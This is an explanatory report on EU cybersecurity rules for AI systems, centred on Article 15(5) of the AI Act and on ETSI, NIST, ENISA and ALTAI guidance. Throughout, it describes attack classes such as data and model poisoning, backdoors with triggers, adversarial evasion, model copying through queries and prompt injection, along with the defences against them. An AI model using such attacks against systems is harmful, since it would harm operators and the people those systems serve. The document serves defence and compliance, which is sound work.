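# Cybersecurity of AI systems under EU rules: which attacks developers must anticipate, and how

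## What it means to attack an AI system, and to design one for security

The cybersecurity of an AI system is its protection against people who deliberately try to make it give wrong answers, leak data or stop working. Every computer system needs such protection, but AI systems need some of it in a new form because most contain a model, a mathematical function that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour, and some inputs that look ordinary to a person cause a model to make errors.

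Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, providers of high-risk AI systems must reach a level of cybersecurity that suits the system's purpose. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A system is high-risk if its use is one that the Act lists as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights. Standards bodies and security agencies have written a good deal of advice on how to reach the required level, and most of it starts from the idea that developers should think through possible attacks while they are still building the system. It is much less clear how fully developers can anticipate attacks, and what evidence they could show an inspector afterwards.

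A diagnostic model that misses a rare tumour because its training data held too few examples has an accuracy problem, but if someone deliberately caused the miss, it is a security problem. The usual test results then offer little reassurance, because a model that is right on 99 out of 100 ordinary scans may be wrong on every scan an attacker picks.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

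Security engineers sort attacks by the security property they break. One such property is confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can access information. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training chapter for data protection professionals on an EU-hosted site, gives the example of a model trained on medical records. An attacker who queries the model repeatedly may recover private details about individual patients from its answers, without breaking into the database. The model itself may also be confidential, and a competitor might copy it in much the same way.

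Integrity means that nobody has altered the information and it stays reliable for its intended use. In an example from the same chapter, a hacker slips mislabelled exams into a hospital's records, and a diagnosis program that learns from those records then clears patients who are sick.

Availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it. Flooding a server with traffic is a familiar attack on availability. Learned models are also vulnerable to energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends inputs that make the model use as much computation as possible. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

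The NIST taxonomy uses "privacy" where European documents use "confidentiality", and applies the term to both the training data and the model. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, the taxonomy adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) treats misuse as a related subject and leaves it outside the scope of its 2025 guide to AI security. Developers who work from the NIST taxonomy will therefore plan for a somewhat different set of attackers than those who work from the ETSI guide, which matters when a rule covers "all" attacks.

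### Why a learned model is hard to repair

In one scenario in the ETSI guide, a mid-size software company takes a freely available classification model, trains it further on additional data, and hosts the result as a service that detects fraudulent payments. During training, a program goes through past transactions, each with a label such as "fraud" or "legitimate". It compares the model's prediction with the label and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the parameters encode whatever pattern best separated the fraudulent transactions from the legitimate ones. No developer specified this pattern, and it may be hard to describe in words.

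Suppose the service starts to let through a certain kind of fraudulent transfer. In ordinary software, an engineer would find the faulty condition, correct it and ship a patch. Engineers can fix the code around the fraud detector this way, but the decision depends on the model's parameters, and no single line represents "transfers of this kind". *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, points out that because a model's decision rules come from its data, an attacker can change those rules by tampering with the data.

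Repair is correspondingly slow. If bad records caused the fault, the company has to find them, remove them and retrain the model. A similar problem arises when people want their own data removed from a model, and Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of methods for this. Exact methods retrain from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate methods adjust the parameters to cancel a record's influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. The company could also leave the model unchanged and put a rule in front of it that blocks the offending transfers. This may be enough for a known pattern, but it does not address patterns the company has not yet noticed.

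Finding the fault may be the harder part. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint analysis by the French cybersecurity agency and partners in eighteen other countries, lists the opacity of models as a separate security problem because it makes the root cause of an error harder to find. The search is harder still for a buyer. Programmers can read open-source code for flaws, but Vassilev and colleagues doubt that organisations can audit a model's weights (its parameters) in the same way. They also note that mathematicians can often prove a cryptographic algorithm secure under stated conditions, while the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no proofs of that strength. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

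### The model and the system around it

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. The fraud detector also includes the payment feed, the code that turns payments into numbers, the interface through which client banks send queries, the logs, the staff accounts and the servers. As ANSSI stresses, all of this is open to the same attacks as any other IT system, and protecting it is a task for conventional cybersecurity. An AI-specific vulnerability, by contrast, exists because the system uses a learned model.

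Both routes can lead to the same loss. A thief might obtain the fraud model with a stolen administrator password, or approximate it by sending thousands of payments and recording the verdicts. Multi-factor authentication stops the password thief but not the queries. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks on the statistical side of AI in their taxonomy, but they cite studies of real-world vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders do best when they consider the whole system together, including data and model supply chains, software, networks and storage.

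A system's design can make up for a weak model or make it much more dangerous. An attacker who fools the fraud detector gains one payment if the detector only flags payments for a clerk to review, but can lock out customers if it can freeze accounts on its own. ANSSI recommends that developers match a system's autonomy to how critical its actions are, and connect it to other systems only where the use requires it. The NIST taxonomy goes further, advising developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and build the application so that an attacker who controls the model's outputs can do little harm.

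### What an attacker can touch at each stage

The agencies divide an AI system's life into slightly different stages, but the order is always roughly data collection, training, testing, deployment, updates and retirement. Attackers can reach different assets at each stage.

During data collection, an attacker may insert records, alter them, or change only their labels. A company's own transaction log is fairly hard to access, but many parties may have handled a public dataset or one from a broker.

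Training exposes the training code, the software libraries it imports, the downloaded base model and the computers on which everything runs to attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the source code might modify even the random number generator. Insiders are a greater concern here than strangers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to set up dedicated environments for development and tuning, give people no more access than they need, and keep training data inside those environments unless it comes from public sources.

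Test data are worth stealing because an attacker who knows which cases the developers will check can make a tampered model behave well on them. If the developers draw the test cases from the same polluted source as the training data, the tests will mark the model's errors as correct.

Once an AI system is deployed, outsiders can send it inputs and read its outputs, though they usually cannot reach its parameters or training data. If the system fetches documents or web pages, they can also plant text in material that the model will later process.

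Developers can easily overlook the risk from updates. When the fraud company retrains its model on last month's payments, its customers' transactions become training data, including those of criminals. People who could previously only send queries can then influence the model. The NSA and its partners therefore want developers to verify and validate the model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to handle that material as strictly as the original training data.

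Drives, backups, configuration files and copies of the model remain after an AI system is retired. ETSI requires secure deletion when an organisation decommissions a system. It also has a provision for organisations that transfer a model or its data to someone else, since the recipient can inherit security problems.

### Writing a threat model

Developers cannot defend all of this equally well, so they write a threat model that states who might attack, what the attackers want, what they know and what they can access. The NIST taxonomy provides terms for describing these. An attacker's goal is to break one of the properties above or, for generative systems, to misuse the system. An attacker may control some of the training data (with or without its labels), the parameters, the source code, or the inputs or documents that reach the running system, or may only be able to send queries and read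 the answers.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the model's answers reveal. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they go through interfaces that are open for normal use. Developers assume a white-box attacker in order to test a system against the worst case, which includes people who know exactly what defences it has.

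A threat model for the fraud detector might describe a group of card thieves who want their payments to pass as legitimate. They can make small payments and see which ones clear. They know which public model the service started from, but they have never seen the company's own data or the final parameters. In the taxonomy's terms, this is an integrity goal with query access and grey-box knowledge. The company can test for this threat by giving a hired tester the public model and a budget of a thousand payments, then counting the frauds that get through. That test would reveal very little about the threat from an employee of the company's data supplier, who can alter training records but never touches the live service.

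A threat model can also go out of date even if nothing in the system changes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers often copy a model to prepare for another attack, since a good copy gives them nearly white-box knowledge of the original. Developers therefore can't safely assume that the model will stay secret. Partly for this reason, ETSI recommends regular reviews of the threat model. It also requires developers to repeat the threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting.

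*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the familiar point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to close every gap. The literature describing such gaps in AI is also growing. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 works on adversarial machine learning on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and they present their taxonomy as a sorting of common attack classes without claiming that it is exhaustive. A team therefore cannot literally "consider all attacks", but it can consider every class of attack and record which ones apply to its system and why.

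### Security by design

Security by design in machine learning means choosing the data, model, architecture and tests with attackers in mind, instead of adding protection to a finished system. ETSI's baseline requirements, first published in April 2025 as technical specification TS 104 223, set out what this involves. They build on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies and on a UK code of practice, according to the trade association techUK in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

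A European Standard, EN 304 223, has since replaced the specification. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw anything that conflicted with it. It keeps the same structure of thirteen principles in five phases. One change is that outside documents such as ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, went from necessary references to informative ones.

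| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
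| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

A European Standard creates a presumption that whoever follows it meets the legal requirement only if it is a harmonised standard, written at the European Commission's request and with its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), links the standard to no directive or regulation. Judging by that entry, a provider who follows it can show a respectable record of work but is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

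Nine of ETSI's thirteen principles apply before deployment. ETSI gives no cost figures for any of them, but the way training works helps explain the early emphasis, because some decisions that cost almost nothing to make are very expensive to reverse.

The clearest case is the decision to use AI at all. ETSI requires developers to assess and document the security risks as part of that decision. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a simpler, rule-based system as a reasonable choice when the data are sensitive or the decisions critical. Few managers will want to accept that conclusion after a year of development.

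Record-keeping is also easier to do from the start than to add later. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where such data came from. It recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, which a script can save during download. Two years later, the web page may have changed or vanished, and without these records nobody can tell whether a reported attack affected the dataset. Sensitive data is also easier to remove before training. Leaving out a column takes a minute, whereas removing its influence from a finished model with any certainty requires retraining.

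Surplus capability also becomes harder to remove over time. ETSI uses the example of a model that handles several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. Each unused input channel gives attackers another way in. A developer can choose a narrower model at the start, but switching later requires new integration work and another round of security tests, which ETSI recommends after any major update. Permissions also become harder to remove, because other teams come to rely on the access the system already has.

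A developer can still add some protections once a service is running, such as monitoring, input filters or a cap on queries, without changing the model. These are useful, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers trying to copy a model can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

ETSI is less clear about what it expects this procedure to achieve than about the procedure itself. It requires developers, without qualification, to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". A page later, it concedes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply. These provisions are consistent only if "withstand" means something short of immunity. Developers can realistically produce the paperwork that ETSI asks for: the initial risk assessment, the audit trail for data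 and models, the threat model and the test results. If they cannot resolve a threat, ETSI requires them to tell the organisation that will run the system, so that it can plan for the threat.

Five classes of attack cover most of what belongs in an AI system's threat model: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks and prompt injection. Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists all of these except prompt injection, along with the vaguer "model flaws".

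## The voluntary guidance of 2019 to 2023: asking developers about every kind of attack

Five years before the AI Act, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was already asking developers about attacks on AI systems. The European Commission had set up this independent group of 52 experts in June 2018. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. Security is part of the second requirement, technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan.

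### The pilot list and its revision

A requirement that systems be "resilient and secure" gives developers little to work with, so the group added an assessment list and invited organisations to try it out between 26 June and 1 December 2019. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection, adapted the list for data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. PANELFIT's *Checklist* has five items under "resilience to attack and security". The controller confirms that it:

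- assessed potential forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable;
- considered different types of vulnerability, "such as data pollution, physical infrastructure and cyber-attacks";
- took measures to keep the system intact and resilient under attack;
- checked how the system behaves in unexpected situations;
- considered whether the system has dual uses, meaning harmful as well as legitimate ones, and if so took precautions, which might include not deploying it.

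Although these checklist items do not use the word "all", "potential forms of attack" has no upper limit and "such as" leaves the list of vulnerabilities open. A developer could stop after the three examples or keep looking for attacks indefinitely. The examples also fit together poorly, because physical infrastructure is a target rather than a method of attack, and data pollution may be the result of a cyber-attack. The checklist mentions adversarial attacks only in its next part, as a reason to have a fallback plan.

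The High-Level Expert Group on AI revised the list after fifty in-depth interviews with companies, two public questionnaires and a call for examples of good practice. The revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, was published on 17 July 2020 and contains considerably more specific security questions.

| Subject | Pilot list of 2019, as PANELFIT adapted it | ALTAI, 2020 |
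|---|---|---|
| Attacks in general | Potential forms of attack | Potential forms of attack, and how exposed the system is to cyber-attacks |
| Examples of vulnerabilities | Data pollution, physical infrastructure, cyber-attacks | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion, with their possible entry points |
| Protection | Integrity and resilience against attacks | Integrity, robustness and overall security over the system's lifecycle |
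| Testing | Behaviour in unexpected situations | Red-teaming or penetration testing, in which people play the attacker |
| Outside standards | No item | Cybersecurity certification or compliance with specific security standards |
| Updates | No item | How long users will receive security updates |

The new examples are attacks on the model and its data, whereas the old ones could have applied to almost any computer system. The new ones roughly match three of the five classes in this reference: data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The examples omit model poisoning and prompt injection, although the question about "potential forms of attacks" is broad enough to include them.

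ALTAI defines model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, which could mislead a careful reader. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, later used "model extraction" for attacks that obtain information about the model, and listed inversion among the attacks that recover training data. A hospital that followed ALTAI's definition might therefore check whether a competitor could copy its diagnostic model, but not whether someone could use the model to reconstruct patient records.

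### Who had to answer the questions

Developers did not have to answer these questions, at least where no EU funding was involved. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) describes the guidelines as "not legally binding" and not an official Commission document. The group expected developers to obey existing law, such as data protection law, and offered the guidelines to complement it. The group did not make ALTAI binding either. Organisations may use the parts that suit them and add others, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list is trustworthy.

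*EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2019), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reported calls to clarify the guidelines and adopt binding rules on matters such as transparency and face recognition. Article 15 of the AI Act later made cybersecurity a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, though *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds legal shortcomings in the provision.

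In the meantime, the EU could set conditions for projects it funded. EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) tells applicants with AI projects to explain the ethics risks and how they will reduce them. Where relevant, applicants also need a detailed risk assessment and a mitigation plan for development, deployment and the period afterwards. They must keep any documents they do not submit because the funding body may ask for them later, which makes the process much closer to an inspection than anything in ALTAI.

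Yet the guide hardly covers attacks. It cites the expert group's guidelines as the source of its "key prerequisites" but includes only six of the seven requirements, omitting technical robustness and safety. Applicants must check the security of their data and, where relevant, show that the system is safe, but none of the questions in the AI checklist concerns someone deliberately trying to make the system fail.

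The Commission's research department also commissioned advice on building ethics into AI projects from the start. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) sets out six principles, again without a separate one for robustness. It covers security under privacy, calling for strong measures against data breaches and leaks. A research team could follow that advice by using encrypted storage and strict access rules, and still train its model on a poisoned public dataset. Applicants did not have to follow this approach, and the document states that it is not official EU guidance.

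### Ticking the box without doing the work

A developer can answer "yes" to every question on such a list without doing anything. PANELFIT's version makes this particularly easy because it turns the expert group's questions into statements with a box to tick beside each. A manager could tick "The controller assessed potential forms of attacks" after a five-minute conversation. The form has no space to record which attacks the controller assessed, who did the work or what they found.

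The expert group was aware of the problem. It wrote in the 2018 draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" but about a continuous process, and that no assessment list would ever be exhaustive. For ALTAI, it recommended a mixed team that might include developers, data scientists, lawyers, procurement staff, managers and the people who will use the system. Such a team is more likely to notice a false "yes". But this recommendation was also voluntary, so one person could still fill in the list alone.

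The objection applies to some questions more than others. A company that claims a cybersecurity certificate can produce it, and one that has hired testers should have their report. If a company has promised its users three years of security updates, they can hold it to that. But a company that says it "considered" different vulnerabilities may have no evidence of this, even if it did.

Even the better questions leave gaps. One ALTAI question is whether the developer red-teamed the system, but it does not specify how long the test should last or how much the testers should know. The fraud-detection company from ETSI's scenario could answer "yes" after one afternoon of trial payments, even if nobody had looked at its data supplier.

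Asking developers about attacks still has some merit. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) notes that data science teams in particular had for years not treated cybersecurity as a priority. A data scientist who first reads about data poisoning in a checklist may then check where the training data came from. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because the piloting gathered feedback on how to improve the list, not evidence that systems became harder to attack. The lists probably helped developers who already meant to secure their systems more than they pressured those who did not.

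### ENISA's catalogue of threats and controls

Developers who wanted to secure their AI systems needed to know which attacks to look for and what to do about each. ENISA surveyed threats to AI in 2020, and its 2021 report linked threats to specific weaknesses and countermeasures.

For the 2021 report, ENISA collected more than 200 documents on machine learning, about a hundred of them on security. It selected 40 of the most commonly used algorithms, from linear regression and decision trees to the language model GPT-3, and sorted them by the problem they address, the data they take and how they learn. It then listed the threats, starting from its 2020 survey, and matched them with security measures from research papers and general security standards. A working group of outside experts commented at each stage.

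The sorting matters because some attacks work only on some algorithms. An attacker can corrupt labels only if the algorithm learns from labelled examples, as the fraud detector does. ENISA also recorded which algorithms give a probability with each answer, such as "fraud, 95%". These probabilities can help an attacker work out how to change an input, so one of ENISA's measures is to show users only the answer. ENISA adds that attackers often need very little information anyway.

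ENISA arrived at six main threats:

- **Evasion:** the attacker makes small changes to an input to cause a wrong output.
- **Oracle attacks:** the attacker sends chosen inputs and learns about the model or its training data from the outputs.
- **Poisoning:** the attacker alters the data or the model to change its behaviour.
- **Model or data disclosure:** information leaks out, for example through poor access control.
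- **Compromise of components:** the attacker tampers with something the application relies on, such as an open-source library.
- **Failure or malfunction:** the application stops working properly, whether through an attack or by accident.

Seven sub-threats add detail and include human error and staff failing to report an incident, so the catalogue covers more than deliberate attacks. The catalogue omits prompt injection, now one of the main attacks on AI assistants, even though GPT-3, a model that takes written instructions, is one of the 40 algorithms. A team that worked through every entry in December 2021 would have missed this attack, despite being thorough by the standards of the day.

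ENISA lists 37 security controls to counter the threats. Only 16 are specific to machine learning. The other 21 are conventional measures such as access rules, documentation, backups and checks on suppliers. ENISA included them even though its report leaves out threats to the supporting infrastructure.

### Following one threat to its controls

In the catalogue, for example, ENISA considers poisoning possible at eight of the ten stages in a model's life, all except testing and evaluation. It links poisoning to eleven weaknesses, and each weakness to at least one control.

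Suppose criminals get some of their payments labelled "legitimate" in the fraud detector's next round of training data. ENISA calls this label modification and traces it to unreliable sources of labels. The company should find out who assigns the labels and whether they are reliable. If a clerk marks every payment that no customer disputes within a week as legitimate, criminals can exploit that rule with fraud that customers take longer to notice.

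Some bad records may still get through. A second weakness is that nobody looks for them, and the control is to remove suspicious samples from the dataset before training. A third weakness is a model that is easy to poison, for which ENISA suggests a more resilient design such as bagging. In bagging, developers train several models on different random samples of the data and combine their answers, so a few bad records have less influence on the result.

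The company could also enlarge its training set so that poisoned data makes up a smaller share of it. According to ENISA, this works better against attackers who want to make the model less accurate overall than against those who want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The extra data has to come from reliable sources, or it may be poisoned too.

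ENISA's last check is done on the finished model, after the usual evaluation. One technique, STRIP, alters the inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. Heavy alterations tend to change the prediction for an ordinary input, but the prediction can stay the same if the input contains a backdoor trigger. ENISA warns that the technique may take a lot of computing time and be impractical for large datasets.

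A company that follows this route can produce a table listing each weakness, the control it chose and how it applied that control, so an inspector can see which entries are missing. The table cannot show how well the controls work. ENISA concludes that there is "no silver bullet" for attacks on machine learning, since attackers who adapt may get round some defences, and that nobody evaluates the specialised controls in a standardised way. Two companies could apply the same control with very different results, and an inspector would have no common measure for comparing them.

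Some controls also conflict with other security or performance goals. ENISA recommends models whose decisions people can understand, but such models can make adversarial examples easier to construct. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person's data, may greatly reduce the model's performance. A developer can therefore have a good reason to leave a control out, and ENISA wants the choice to depend on a risk assessment of the particular use.

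### From the model to the whole organisation

The Commission then asked ENISA for broader guidance. ENISA's earlier reports did not fully cover the infrastructure around AI systems, their supply chains or their life cycle from concept to retirement. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for ENISA, arranges the necessary work in three layers. The first covers the basic security of the computers, networks, data and people an AI system depends on. The second covers threats and controls specific to AI in any industry, and the third adds practices for particular sectors, such as health or energy.

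For the fraud detector, the first layer would include staff passwords and server updates, the second would include the checks for poisoned payments, and the third would add the financial sector's requirements. This order reflects Polemi and Praça's main recommendation to treat AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing security work. They also want risk assessments to be measurable and continue throughout the system's life.

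By this time the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and Polemi and Praça expected it to enter into force before the technical standards were ready. They offered their collection of good practices partly to fill that gap. They also surveyed the national authorities responsible for AI or cybersecurity about how they checked, or planned to check, that developers met security requirements, and found the authorities poorly prepared.

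## Article 15(5) of the AI Act: what the law demands

Article 15 of the AI Act made some of this voluntary work compulsory for high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph deals with attackers. Article 15 does not apply to other AI systems, and the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, under separate articles.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under other EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the purposes in Annex III to the Act. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among its examples. Article 15 would apply to a company that sells CV-sorting software to employers. It would probably not apply to the payment-fraud detector, because Annex III excludes the detection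 of financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring.

That company is the provider, and Article 15 binds it if it sells in the EU, wherever its offices are. An employer who uses the software is a deployer and has lighter duties. But under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. So a personnel department that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants might have to meet all of Article 15 without having developed anything.

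### The wording, phrase by phrase

Under Article 15(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle", as Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They suggest that consistent performance could mean that a measure such as accuracy varies little over time. This is harder to apply to security because attackers improve. A CV sorter left unchanged for two years may still rank honest CVs as well as before but be much easier to fool.

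Article 15(5) begins with a general requirement that high-risk systems be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). Recital 76, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, calls them "malicious third parties" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks*). Recitals are not strictly binding, but according to Nolte and colleagues they have carried great authority in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

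Unauthorised third parties clearly include someone who breaks into the company's servers and, less obviously, a job applicant who manipulates a CV to fool the software. Applicants have permission to send CVs, but not to tamper with the ranking. Article 15(5) also names attacks that work through ordinary inputs, which would make little sense if it did not cover attackers who have permission to use the system.

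It is less clear whether Article 15(5) covers attacks by the provider's own staff, since an employee who corrupts the training data is hardly a third party. The provider would still be unwise to ignore insiders, because the appropriate level of cybersecurity required by Article 15(1) is not limited to outside threats.

Article 15(5) also covers attacks that extract information without altering the system, such as copying the model or finding out whether a particular person's CV was in the training data. The phrase "alter their use, outputs or performance" seems to exclude these attacks, but the article lists confidentiality attacks further down, and Recital 76 adds attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". The recital also covers the computers and networks the AI system runs on, so a provider is responsible for conventional cybersecurity too.

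The main limit on the duty is that technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues take "risks" to mean risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the three concerns of the Act. A CV sorter, for example, is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can deny people work, perhaps in a discriminatory way. They consider two readings of "relevant circumstances". The narrow reading covers only circumstances important to the particular purpose. The broader one excludes only circumstances nobody could have known or foreseen. It is based on Article 13, which requires providers to tell deployers about "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect cybersecurity.

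Finally, Article 15(5) turns to AI-specific vulnerabilities and names the attacks.

| Term in Article 15(5) | Target | Example for the CV sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Someone submits false records of successful hires |
| Model poisoning | Pre-trained components used in training | The company builds on a language model that a stranger has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs | An applicant rewords a CV until the software ranks it first |
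| Confidentiality attacks | Not stated | A rival copies the model, or someone recovers applicants' data |
| Model flaws | Not stated | Open to argument |

The Act defines model poisoning more narrowly than researchers usually do, leaving out tampering with a finished model. If an intruder changed the CV sorter's parameters after training, only the Act's general requirement of resilience would cover the attack.

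Solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The Act does not define the five verbs, but the CV company's case shows what they could mean in practice. To prevent poisoned hiring records, the company could accept feedback only from employers it has verified. It could detect them by comparing each month's records with earlier ones, and respond to a suspicious batch by suspending retraining and warning its customers. Resolving the attack would mean deleting the records and retraining the model. "Control for" is an odd phrase here, but it probably means limiting the harm from whatever remains, for instance by having a recruiter review rejected applications.

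Most of these verbs would be pointless if prevention always worked, so the legislators evidently expected some attacks to succeed. This is easy to miss in the short summary above the article on the European Commission's page, because the summary mentions only measures to "prevent" attacks. It also leaves out model flaws.

The words "where appropriate" apply to all these measures. A company that trains its model from scratch, for example, needs no defence against tampering with pre-trained components. However, Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must at least assess each item in the list, so a provider who leaves out a measure should be able to explain why.

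Article 15(5) also mentions only technical solutions, whereas the paragraph on robustness requires "technical and organisational measures". Data protection law and the EU's main cybersecurity directive also require both for security. It is therefore unclear whether Article 15(5) obliges a provider to train staff or restrict who may approve new training data. Article 17 partly addresses this by requiring a quality management system with procedures for handling data and clear responsibilities for staff.

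### What "model flaws" can mean

The last item in the list, "model flaws", does not fit the sentence, because a flaw is not an attack. Nolte and colleagues found no established equivalent for the term in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is often a bug, meaning a programmer's mistake in the code. Reading "model flaws" this way would add very little, because a bug that lets an attacker in is already a system vulnerability. It would also be inconsistent with the other items, since data poisoning and adversarial examples work on models without bugs.

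They argue instead that model flaws are those through which someone can exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. Suppose the CV sorter has learned that good candidates tend to have long CVs, and so favours length itself. This is an accuracy problem when applicants are honest, but it also becomes a security problem once a coaching website advises people to paste in three pages of padding.

On this reading, the term gives developers a reason to examine the model itself as well as a catalogue of attacks. They can add irrelevant text to test CVs and see whether the ranking changes, even if nobody has yet used the trick. But a learned model may contain many such shortcuts, and no test can show that developers have found them all. The reading is useful only if "where appropriate" limits how long they must search.

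Nolte and colleagues also propose a test for deciding which vulnerabilities are AI-specific. The provider imagines replacing the AI model with a non-AI one, such as a set of rules written by experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. Vulnerability to poisoned training records meets this test because fixed rules do not learn from records. A stolen administrator password would work just as well after the replacement, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific.

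In other cases, the test's result depends on which replacement the provider has in mind. An applicant might fool the learned model by filling a CV with fashionable keywords, but the same trick would fool a simple rule that counts keywords. If the provider picks that rule as the replacement, the test would classify a fairly typical adversarial example as a conventional vulnerability. The classification matters little, because AI-specific vulnerabilities are a subset of system vulnerabilities in this account, and the general requirement of resilience covers the whole set.

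### Must a provider consider every attack?

The answer depends on whether "consider" means finding risks or reducing them, because the Act sets different limits on each.

Article 9 requires providers to set up a risk management system and identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any further risks that emerge after the system goes on the market. Article 9 does not mention attackers, but an applicant can manipulate the CV sorter while an employer uses it exactly as intended. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

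A provider therefore has to look only for foreseeable attacks. If researchers have published an attack on similar software, the provider can hardly call it unforeseeable. An attack that no one has yet imagined is outside the duty until someone discovers it. The provider then has to deal with it, because Article 9 requires regular review throughout the system's life. Prompt injection, for example, is not in ENISA's 2021 catalogue, but no provider could plausibly claim to be unaware of it now.

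Article 9(3) also limits risk management to risks that providers can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this might exclude attacks with no known defence, but probably few of them, because a provider can nearly always tell deployers about the problem, and a warning to check suspicious rankings by hand is technical information.

Once the provider has found a risk, Article 9(5) requires it first to remove or reduce that risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Some risk may remain if it is acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall.

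There is a good case for reading these duties broadly. The list of attacks is open-ended, because solutions "shall include" measures against the named ones, and the opening requirement of resilience makes no exception for unusual methods. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also an objective standard, so it would protect providers who keep up with the research much better than those who ignore it. Public catalogues of attacks make it increasingly difficult for providers to claim ignorance.

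The case for a limited reading rests on proportionality. Article 15(5) uses "appropriate" twice, and Article 8 ties every requirement to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider does not have to adopt a defence that exists only in one laboratory's experiments. Nolte and colleagues support this reading because nobody can anticipate all types of attack. They add that complete protection cannot be guaranteed even against a known type, because attackers adapt to each defence.

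They find support for the first point, that the law does not require perfect foresight, in the rule on residual risk. But that rule concerns how much danger may remain after the provider has acted, and a provider can only judge a remaining danger it knows about. The words "reasonably foreseeable" support the point better.

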